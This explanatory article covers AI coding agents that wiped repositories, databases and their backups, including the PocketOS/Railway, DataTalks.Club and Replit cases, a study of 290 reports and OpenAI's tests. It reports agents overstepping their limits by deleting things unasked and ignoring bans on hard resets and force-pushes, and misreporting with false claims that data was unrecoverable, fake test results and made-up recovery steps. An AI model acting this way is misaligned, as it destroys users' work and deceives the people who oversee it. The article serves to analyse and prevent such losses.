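In Claude Code issue 30816, an agent ran `rm -rf` on an entire folder tree and destroyed months of production code in neighbouring directories. A deletion this broad removes every repository under the path, so a second clone in the next folder provides no protection.

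A sandbox would prevent many of the wider deletions, but it usually leaves `.git` exposed. AI Hero, a training site for developers, makes this point about Docker Sandbox, which lets Claude Code run unattended inside a small virtual machine. The agent can't reach outside the project directory, but that directory contains the project's history as well as the files the agent needs to edit. If the sandbox also contains credentials for the code host, the agent can force-push.

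The number of deleted files is a poor indicator of whether the history survived. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 2026) repeats a claim from a since-deleted Reddit post that Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project tree in 103 seconds. The developer could restore most tracked files within minutes if `.git` survived or if they had pushed recently, but without either, even a deletion one hundredth of that size could be permanent.

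### What saved the work

These cases differ more in which copies survived than in what the agent did.

| Case | What disappeared | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|
| Saidi, a person's mistake | Two weeks of commits, from the branch locally and on GitHub | Git, which still had the commits |
| buildersitch | About 25 commits and some current files | The agent's session logs |
| kingarrrt | A submodule's local history | A ZFS snapshot |
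| Claude Code issue 34514 | `.git`, more than 76 unpushed commits, then the remaining code | Nothing reported |
| *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* | A repository and the other contents of its parent folder | A new clone, for the repository only |

The cause of the last case is uncertain. The user suspected Cursor's agent but also asked whether macOS could be responsible. After cloning the repository again and asking Cursor for help with a build problem, the user lost both the repository and the parent folder's contents a second time. The repository was easy to replace from the server, but the other files in that folder had never been stored there.

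In these cases, the copies that helped people recover their work came from routine processes: Git's own storage, the filesystem's snapshots, the harness's logs and an earlier push. None came from a backup that the agent had made as a precaution. These are only a few cases, and people are more likely to write up a dramatic failure than a backup branch that worked. Still, the cases suggest that users shouldn't count on an agent to make a backup before it runs a dangerous command.

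Frequent pushes would have been the easiest protection against the two worst losses. Buildersitch's commits and the 76 in issue 34514 each existed on only one machine, and pushing to a private repository after each commit would have kept a copy elsewhere. The agent can push unfinished work to its own branch, which leaves `main` unchanged. However, an agent that can push can usually also force-push, which can overwrite the remote copy, unless the server has rules against it.

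Replit automates this by giving each project a second remote called `gitsafe-backup`. A user can fetch it to see the full commit history, including the agent's checkpoints. Replit also documents how to restore a repository from it when `.git` is badly corrupted. The first step is to check that the remote is listed. Git normally stores the addresses of remotes in `.git/config`, so if the whole `.git` directory was deleted, the user may have to find the address elsewhere.

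If `.git` is gone but the working files remain, those files may be the only copy of the unpushed work. The user should stop the agent and copy the files to another disk before running any Git command. They can then clone the remote into a new directory, copy the saved files over it and commit the result. This loses the individual unpushed commits but keeps their combined result, which the rebase in issue 34514 failed to keep.

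A repository can appear to have lost its history when its `.git` directory has only been renamed. Cline, an open-source coding agent, renames `.git` to `.git_disabled` while saving checkpoints, and according to one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an interruption can leave it that way. Renaming the directory back should restore everything. But if an agent runs `git init` first, it creates an empty repository beside the real one, which makes `.git_disabled` look like a leftover that can be deleted.

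## Databases and servers deleted together with their backups

A company's database is easier to lose completely than a repository that several people have cloned, because nobody routinely clones the database. The only other copies are usually backups made by the hosting company, which the customer manages from the same account as the database. Hosting companies let programs manage that account through an API, a set of requests for creating, changing and deleting servers and disks. Each request carries a token, a long string that works like a password, so an agent that finds a token can make any request it permits.

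### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a volume, which is a virtual disk attached to a server. In April 2026 an agent deleted that volume in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway's side comes from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Together they give this sequence:

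1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing, and ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool.
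4. It used `curl`, a program for making web requests, to send the API a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID.
5. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, meaning the live one, and its backups disappeared with it.

Only Crane describes the credential mismatch and the token's original purpose. The two accounts otherwise agree on the last three steps. Abdelwahab adds that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind that Railway issues.

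Someone deleting the same volume from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the API had no such delay. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "skipped past" Railway's protections by calling an old part of the API directly. This isn't evidence of evasion, since neither account suggests that the agent knew about the website's delay, and a deployment script would have called the API in the same way.

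Crane and Railway describe the loss of the backups differently. According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says that a cascading delete, in which deleting one record also deletes the records that depend on it, made the backups "look unavailable" on the website. Crane's account implies that the backup data was gone, while Abdelwahab's leaves open that only the entries pointing to it were deleted. In either case, one request with one token cut the customer off from both the volume and its backups, at least at first.

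The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, but some reports give 25 April, which is probably the date of Crane's post about it. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives the later date, and others call 25 April a Friday, although it was a Saturday. Tom's Hardware (2026) shows Crane's post with a date of 25 April. In the post, Crane calls the day of writing Saturday, says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and refers to "one Friday afternoon". He also says that Railway advertised its connection for AI agents on 23 April, the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also lists the case under 24 April.

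Reports of a three-month-old backup and of a full recovery are both correct, but they describe different days. On the Saturday, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so he spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up within those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment provider was still billing them. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) describes this stage and, read alone, suggests that the recent data was permanently lost.

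On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) called the restoration "apparently" complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. PocketOS had been running on the old backup in the meantime, so someone presumably had to merge the recovered data with what customers had entered since Saturday.

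Railway has not said which copy it used. Abdelwahab says the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data in case a data centre fails, even if the customer hasn't set up backups. Railway may have used those, or it may have used the volume's own backups if the cascading delete had removed only their entries and not their contents. PocketOS couldn't have used either without Railway's help, and 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

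### Why the "confession" explains little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a written confession. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as testimony, with the agent "on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details the chatbot had reported about itself.

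A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. By the time Crane asked for one, the conversation contained the safety rules and the agent's commands, and Crane knew that production data was missing. A list of the rules those commands had broken is a natural continuation, whatever led the model to issue the commands. The model can reread the conversation, but it can't inspect the computation that produced an earlier step. Asking why also prompts the model to give a reason, and chat models readily accept blame when a user is unhappy with them.

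The agent's confession is open to doubt because the rule it quoted forbids only destructive Git commands, such as force-pushes and hard resets, that the user hasn't requested. A request to Railway's API is not a Git command. The agent applied the rule to the deletion only afterwards, by arguing that deleting a volume is far worse than a force-push. That is a sensible moral argument, but it is not evidence that the agent considered the rule before acting and ignored it. Crane says that the project had its own safety rules, so another rule may have covered the deletion more directly.

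The cause of the deletion matters because different causes need different fixes. If the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, a token confined to staging would have prevented the loss, while a more strongly worded rule might have changed nothing. If the agent never considered which environment the volume belonged to, the token would also have helped, and a requirement to look up the volume first might have too. It is plausible that the agent confused the two volumes, since the task was in staging and the request contained only an ID, which didn't show the volume's environment. However, the only direct evidence for this is the agent's own account.

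The session log would be better evidence, with every file the agent read, every command in order and anything the model wrote before it sent the request. Crane's post includes the request and the confession, but not the steps in between. Railway's statement is stronger evidence on the points it covers, because the company could see the request and the token's permissions without asking the model.

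### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

The cause of the second case is much better documented. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the servers and database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The database held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the real resources it manages. `terraform apply` compares the description with the state file and creates whatever is missing. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file. The same command can be harmless or very damaging, depending on which state file is in use.

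He wanted to add a second website to the DataTalks.Club setup on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing a network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so he told it to combine them. He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

On the evening of 26 February, the agent ran `terraform apply`. With no state file, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began creating a second set. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the command and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, using the AWS command-line tool. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production infrastructure.

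The agent then said that it couldn't finish the deletion with AWS's tool and would run `terraform destroy`. It argued that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner because Terraform had created them. That was true of the duplicates, and Grigorev found the argument logical and let the command run. With the old state file in place, the command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers. Grigorev discovered this only when he saw that the course site was down.

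The deletion also removed the automated snapshots. Amazon's database service normally deletes a database's automated backups along with the database, unless the request includes an option to keep them. It does not delete snapshots that a user made manually. Grigorev had expected the nightly snapshots to be there, and he admits he had never fully tested a restore.

The AWS console listed no snapshots, although its event log showed that the service had made one at 2 a.m. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and filed a new ticket. About 40 minutes later, AWS confirmed that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots, but its staff had found one snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The largest table he mentions, which stored course answers, had 1,943,200 rows. If AWS restored the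 2 a.m. snapshot, it was about 21 hours old when the agent ran the command, and any homework students submitted after 2 a.m. would have been missing.

### Replit and the false report about rollback

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building on the service. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The database contained records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies.

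According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent afterward told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of the data. Both statements were wrong, and the rollback worked.

A false report that data is unrecoverable can cause further losses. A user who believes it may start re-entering the data by hand, or wait until the good copy has expired. The false report to Lemkin is also another reason to distrust the PocketOS confession, because in both cases the agent was explaining damage it had caused, and Lemkin was able to test what he was told. Users should check with the provider when an agent says data is unrecoverable, just as they should when it says a backup exists.

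### *The Challenge* and a disputed agent

It isn't clear whether an AI agent erased the finished season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition that the production company Mastiff was making for the Swedish broadcaster TV4. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported on 14 October 2026 that one had, citing unnamed sources. According to Örn's summary for the news site Omni, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), the sources said that Mastiff had given the agent access to the server with the edited episodes, and that many hundreds of days of work were lost.

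TV4's explanation changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first confirmed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent "acting independently" was involved and that the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. At about 3 p.m. TV4 announced that it had investigated the loss and attributed it to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not to AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

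Lindqvist's first statement would still be true if an employee had used an AI tool to carry out the deletion, which may be why Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* concluded that she had stopped short of ruling AI out. She later said outright that the claim about the agent was untrue, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, which relayed a Euronews report. The denial also appeared in the headlines of C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* (2026) and Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026).

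No public evidence supports either version. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. "The human factor" could also mean either that an employee deleted the wrong folder or that an employee gave a program too much access. The case shouldn't count as a confirmed deletion by an agent.

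But no one disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could start again, but the thousands of choices that made up the edit were lost. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November 2026 to an unspecified date in 2027.

### Deleted backups and backups that never worked

| Case | Agent's access | What disappeared | Where the backups lay | Condition of the backups | What came back |
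|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway token for the whole account, found in a file | Production volume with the live database | On the same volume, according to Crane; Railway also kept offsite copies | Recent ones deleted by the same request, or at least hidden; the newest usable one was three months old (stale) | All the data, according to Railway, by 27 April |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Grigorev's AWS account, through Terraform and AWS's command-line tool | Database, network and servers | In AWS, attached to the database | Deleted with the database, but AWS found one snapshot | The database, after about 24 hours |
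| Replit, July 2025 | Live database of the app that the agent was building | Records in that database | With Replit | Usable, although the agent said otherwise | The data, by rollback |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Server with the edited episodes, according to Aftonbladet's sources; TV4 denies that AI was to blame | The finished edit | Not public | Faulty | None of the edit; the raw footage was never lost |

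An agent's command removed backups only in the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume, and the DataTalks.Club agent ran `terraform destroy`. Neither sent a separate command to delete the backups; the provider's software removed them because they belonged to what was being deleted. Neither command contained the word "backup" or "snapshot", so a reviewer would have needed to know how the provider ties backups to the database to see the danger. Crane and Grigorev both learned this from the loss.

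*The Challenge* is a different kind of failure because the backup itself was faulty. It should have restored the edit no matter who or what deleted it. The backup would presumably have been just as useless after a disk failure, and restricting an agent's access would not have fixed it. A test restore might have revealed the fault while the edit still existed.

PocketOS had both problems to some degree. The agent's request deleted the recent backups. If Crane is right about where Railway kept them, the copy he restored on Saturday must have been stored somewhere else, and it was three months old. A nightly export to that other location would have cut the gap in the bookings from three months to less than a day, even with everything on Railway gone.

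In three of the cases, usable data still existed even though it first appeared to be lost. Replit's agent said that every version was gone, the AWS console listed no snapshots, and Railway's website made the backups look unavailable. One likely reason the data survived is that large storage systems often remove an item's entry first and erase its contents later, much as Git keeps commits for a while after someone deletes the branch that led to them. The customer sees only the entries, but the provider's engineers may still be able to reach the contents.

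The provider may hold copies that customers can't see, so it is worth contacting them at once to ask, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Crane's post had spread widely before Railway recovered his data, and Grigorev paid for faster support. Customers whose providers found nothing may also be less likely to publish their stories, so the cases here probably make recovery look more likely than it is.

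### Who was responsible

Crane, the agent's suppliers and Railway could each have prevented the PocketOS loss. Crane could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and made regular backups elsewhere. Cursor and Anthropic supplied an agent that deleted a volume without being asked. Railway ran an API that erased a production volume on a single request.

Crane blames Railway most. The API required no confirmation, deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and nothing warned him that a token for managing domains could delete production data. He also objects to Railway encouraging customers to connect AI agents to the platform. When he reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet Abdelwahab later wrote that the API had always worked this way, which suggests that the danger was not obvious even to Cooper.

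Railway argues in its defence that the request was properly authenticated. Customers' deployment scripts depend on the API carrying out the requests it receives, and it could not distinguish the agent from such a script. Abdelwahab also says that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project and one environment, although he concedes that the token page made it too easy to choose the broadest.

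This seems to contradict Crane's complaint that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Part of the disagreement is over what a token's scope should restrict. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict which project or environment a program can reach, while Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But if the domains belonged to production, Crane would have needed a production token, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description indicates that Railway would have stopped such a token from deleting the volume. Railway was right that Crane had more access than he needed, but the available tokens may not have included one that fit his task, as Crane complained.

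Some of the protections that Abdelwahab lists would not have helped either. Workspace administrators can turn on Guardrails, but its two current policies cover public domains and network connections, not deletion. He also recommends Railway's own connection for AI agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only while the agent uses the connection, because an agent with a shell can still send a request with any other token it finds, as the PocketOS agent did.

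The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to production code. But Crane says the agent was working in staging and he didn't know that the token reached further. A critic could answer that anyone who stores a token should find out what it can do, and that keeping it in an unrelated file doesn't protect it from an agent that can search the disk. The three-month-old backup is harder to excuse. Crane argues, with some justification, that Railway's volume backups were not real backups, but the documentation he quotes had disclosed the problem.

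Crane argues that Cursor advertised protection from destructive actions and that its agent ignored explicit rules. He had paid for a flagship model, so nobody could tell him to use a better one. He also cites earlier failures, including one in December 2025 when a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. These cases support his claim that Cursor's safeguards were unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about this deletion because he doesn't say in his post whether the agent was in Plan Mode or which of Cursor's protections were on.

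When Railway's recovery became public, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Their best defence is probably that the harness passed on an ordinary web request, and that the user's token and the provider's API allowed it to delete the volume. This doesn't excuse the agent's decision to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. Abdelwahab, who has an interest in sharing the blame, fairly points out that a person who knows that production keeps the business running will usually hesitate, while an agent may delete the volume as one more step in fixing an unrelated error.

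Grigorev took the blame, writing "This incident was my fault" (alexeyondata), because he had let the agent run Terraform's commands and relied on backups he hadn't tested. The press largely agreed. Tom's Hardware blamed improper supervision, and Fortune (2026) blamed a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Claude Code had also advised against the shared setup that put the course site at risk. But it later replaced the state file and chose a command that deleted everything listed in it, after Grigorev had asked it to remove only the duplicates. Those errors were still Claude Code's, even though Grigorev accepted responsibility, and a careful human administrator would also have had to answer for them.

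Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it could not blame another company. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones. In the PocketOS case, different companies supplied the agent and the database, and each could point to a precaution that another had missed.

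Of the three parties, the provider can usually prevent the most harm with one change. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API and the backups within days of the PocketOS deletion. That protects customers who have never heard of the case, including those who are careless with tokens or use agents from other vendors. Crane could only have protected PocketOS, and a change to Cursor would not have protected people who use a different harness.

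## How often agents destroy data, and why

Public evidence can't show how often agents destroy data, because people report losses but rarely report sessions that went well. The best available sources are a study of 290 public reports and a series of tests OpenAI runs on its own models. The study is more useful for learning what goes wrong, and the tests are more useful for comparing models.

### The study of 290 reports

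Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were GitHub issues (205). The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of software security flaws (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

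The 290 reports consist of 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The results on damage come from the 207 incidents and exploits, while the results on causes also include the weaknesses, which may never have led to data loss.

The researchers first read 100 reports themselves and defined the labels for damage and causes. An agent then labelled all 290, which gave them a check on their own labels for the first 100 and a first draft for the other 190. They reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went. This is a reasonable way to handle a lot of free text, but reviewers are more likely to accept a suggested label than to choose the same one on their own. In describing their method, the researchers don't report how often they and the agent disagreed,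 so the percentages are best read as approximate.

| Question | Result | Reports counted |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files wrongly 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% | Those where the operation was known |
| Could the user recover? | No 40%, with substantial effort 29%, easily 31% | Those where recoverability was known |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on unaware 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% | Those where the reaction was known |
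| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% | Those where this was known |

Each of the four rows covers the same 207 incidents and exploits, minus the unknowns for that row. The 39% for deletion is therefore at most 81 reports, and the 40% for unrecoverable harm is at most 83. The second figure includes overwritten files as well as deleted ones, so it doesn't measure how many deletions were permanent.

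The unrecoverable 40% consists of 23% with total loss, such as personal files without backups, and 17% with partial loss, such as uncommitted work. In the easiest cases, `git checkout` was enough to recover the data. In harder cases, recovery can require searching several places for fragments. Prejsnar reported in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree* that Cursor's agents had wiped uncommitted files. The company's staff suggested trying the stash list and `git fsck`, then the editor's Timeline view, and Windows File History for anything that `git clean` had removed.

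The 40% may be too high if it relies on unverified user reports. A user who didn't know about the reflog could have reported a recoverable loss as permanent.

An agent's final message is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if there had been no damage, and in one report it erased a file and immediately claimed that no problems had occurred. In another 11%, it gave false accounts, which included fake test results and made-up recovery steps. Made-up recovery steps are especially risky after a deletion because following them can overwrite data that could still be recovered.

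Late discovery is less common but can make a recoverable loss permanent, because by then Git may have garbage-collected the lost objects and the last good backup may have expired. Zhong and colleagues note that users can easily miss deleted code, especially if an error disappears along with it. For the 8% who never noticed, the problem was typically stolen credentials, which security researchers discovered.

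In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project directory, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Frequent commits and pushes would not have protected most of these files. In one case, an agent installing a server corrupted the harness's settings file and then deleted it, along with all the server configurations and access tokens in it.

### What the model did wrong

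Zhong and colleagues list the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. Some reports have more than one cause. Many of the harness and user cases involve command filters that missed a dangerous command or users who had turned off approval prompts. They also distinguish five kinds of model mistake that are relevant to lost history and backups.

In 76 reports, the agent pursued a goal that the user had not set, such as deleting files when the user had asked it to archive or rename them. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), an article about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model deleting files, the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database in July 2026 after the agent decided, unprompted, to run "destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together. Many of them empty a database and fill it with sample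 records, which erases customers' data if the tests run on the production database instead of a test database.

In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but did too much of it. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, describes a case inside the company in which an employee authorised the agent to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed their Git worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone. Forcing the removal skipped Git's check for uncommitted changes, which could have caught the mistake.

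Incorrect tool use, where the agent intends the right thing but gets the command wrong, appears in 27 reports. It can destroy a whole commit history. For example, a `git filter-repo` command destroyed most of the history of buildersitch's project. The agent had already made a backup, but the command rewrote that too, so telling the agent to make one first would not have helped.

The model ignored an instruction in 38 reports. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, describes a sequence that occurred several times despite written bans on most of its steps:

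1. Claude Code stashes the current changes.
2. It makes a bulk text replacement that alters far too many files.
3. It restores the stash, which now conflicts with the altered files.
4. Unable to resolve the conflicts, it runs `git reset --hard`.

The commenter had forbidden hard resets and force-pushes, in capital letters, in a rules file, but the agent ran hard resets anyway and once force-pushed to GitHub. The stashed changes may have survived the resets, because Git keeps a stash entry when restoring it causes conflicts. The force-push was potentially worse because it could remove commits from the server.

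In 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the model's input. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. For example, a user might say early in a session that the top stash contains a half-finished feature and must stay. If the summary leaves this out, the agent may later run `git stash drop` while tidying the repository. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because no model can follow a rule that isn't in its input.

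A forgotten rule and an ignored one look the same to the user, and both can occur in one session. The two counts add up to 66, but only 56 reports fall under unfollowed instructions, so ten must involve both. Users can usually tell which happened from the session log if it records when the harness compacted the conversation and what the summary contained.

(The study also attributes 21 reports to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. These attacks mostly aim to steal secrets or gain access to the machine, though OpenAI lists data destruction among the possible results.)

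Some losses are hard to assign to one cause. *The Agentic Blast Radius* also mentions Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, who reported that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. The agent seems to have done more than it was asked, but the cause may have been a mistake in a command. 0dev, a technology site, reports that OpenAI's later fixes included telling Codex not to reuse the system's environment variables, which are named values that programs share, such as `HOME`, the path to the user's home directory. If an agent's script sets `HOME` to a temporary folder and the new value doesn't take effect, deleting `$HOME` removes the user's files. A rule about staying within the task would not prevent that kind of mistake.

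### What public reports leave out

The study has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so its 290 reports don't give a failure rate. For the same reason, the totals are not a fair way to rank the products. Claude Code has more reports than Codex, but it may have had more users, or users more inclined to file a public issue.

People are also more likely to write about a severe loss. A developer who loses ten minutes of edits can retype them and has little reason to open an issue. The study's 40% for unrecoverable harm is therefore probably higher than the share among all destructive mistakes. The figure is biased in the other direction too, because users can't report missing files they never notice, and companies may prefer not to publish the loss of a customer database.

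Coverage ends in March 2026, and both the models and the ways people use them have changed since. The three Claude Code cases that yurukusa lists came in April and May, and the Sol deletions came in July. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius*, every reported Sol deletion happened in Codex's Full-Access mode, with no sandbox. The setting is therefore probably part of the cause, but we can't tell how much safer the other modes are without knowing how many people use each one.

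### A hard reset blamed on the wrong program

A public report can also be wrong about what caused the damage. In Claude Code issue 40710, filed in late March 2026, a developer reported that the program was running `git reset --hard origin/main` on a project every ten minutes, discarding all uncommitted changes to tracked files. The evidence seemed strong. According to AIToolly's *Claude Code Bug Report* (2026), the issue gave the exact version, 2.1.87, and cited reflog entries showing resets at regular intervals. Untracked files had survived, as they normally do in a hard reset.

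The claim spread within a day. mthwsjc_ (2026) posted it to Hacker News on 29 March as *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*, and AIToolly described the reported behaviour as a critical bug. The next day, Bob (2026) wrote in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* that the resets came from "Claude Code itself".

The reporter then found that the resets and losses came from a tool they had built and were testing on the same machine, not from Claude Code. The tool checked the remote at regular intervals and, when its configuration pointed at a local working directory, hard-reset that directory each time to match the remote.

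The reflog couldn't have revealed this, because it records when a reset happened but not which program ran it. The reporter had also checked the machine's running programs every tenth of a second and seen no Git process around the time of the resets, so code inside Claude Code seemed to be responsible. A commenter on Hacker News objected that a Git command can start and finish between checks, and suggested replacing `git` with a small script that logs every call before passing it on. Another commenter had looked into Claude Code and found nothing that ran this reset, but guessed, also wrongly, that the user had asked the agent to run it on a schedule. A third commenter, also on Hacker News, pointed out a much simpler test, which was to close Claude Code for ten minutes and see whether the resets continued.

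In a second case, described in spikelab's *claude code ate my repo*, the damage came from Claude Code sessions interfering with one another, not from a decision by the model. Ten sessions were running Git commands in one repository and sharing its index. During a four-minute period, one session's command interfered with another's, and the index was briefly missing or damaged. The next `git add` found no index, so it created a new one containing a single file. A commit made from such an index records a project with only that file, as if someone had deleted everything else. The earlier commits still contain the other files, so the damage is far less serious than it looks. A stricter rule against deletion wouldn't have helped, because no session ran a command to delete anything.

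These cases matter for the study's results on causes because Zhong and colleagues often rely on a user's description, written soon after an upsetting loss, when they label a report "wrong goal" or "wrong scope". Such descriptions are probably more reliable about the damage than about its cause. A report that includes a session log showing the destructive command deserves more weight than one that relies on the reflog or the agent's apology.

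### OpenAI's tests of destructive actions

A controlled test avoids some of these problems, because the developer knows how many times the agent ran and what it did each time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduced a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI says simple requests such as "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" can lead to dangerous commands, including `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, hard resets and force-pushes.

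OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits mid-task. This matches complaints from Codex users that the agent had reverted their manual edits as "clean up". OpenAI's observation is better evidence than the complaints alone because the company could examine the sessions.

To change this behaviour, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good results. A second model simulated the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company kept this training for a later model and added text to the Codex command-line program's prompt so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before proceeding.

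| System card | Scores for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5-Codex 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.86, GPT-5.5 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 0.88, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.81, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.73 |

Scores rose from 0.66 to about 0.90 between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, then fell with GPT-5.6. Comparisons are safest within one row, because GPT-5.5 has two different scores. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting that told them to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without this prompting so that the model could work more independently, which may explain the fall. The cards don't give the number of tasks or a margin of error for this test, so part of the difference between 0.88 and 0.83 could be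 chance.

An agent could get a perfect score for avoidance by doing nothing, so the July card adds a stricter measure that counts a run only if the agent both left the user's data alone and completed the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both score 0.44 on this measure, on tasks that OpenAI describes as challenging. In another 39% of its runs, Sol left the data alone but failed at the task.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a harder test that is closer to the losses people complain about. After a long session in a workspace that also contains the user's changes, the agent has to undo only its own work. GPT-5.5 reverted its own work perfectly in 52% of cases and preserved the user's work in 57%. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex were 1% and 8%, even though it had scored 0.88 on the main test. A good score for leaving the user's edits alone during a task is evidently a poor guide to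 whether the agent can safely undo its own changes afterwards.

As OpenAI describes them, none of these tests covers cloud volumes or backups. A model could learn to preserve a user's edits to a source file and still send a request that deletes a database.

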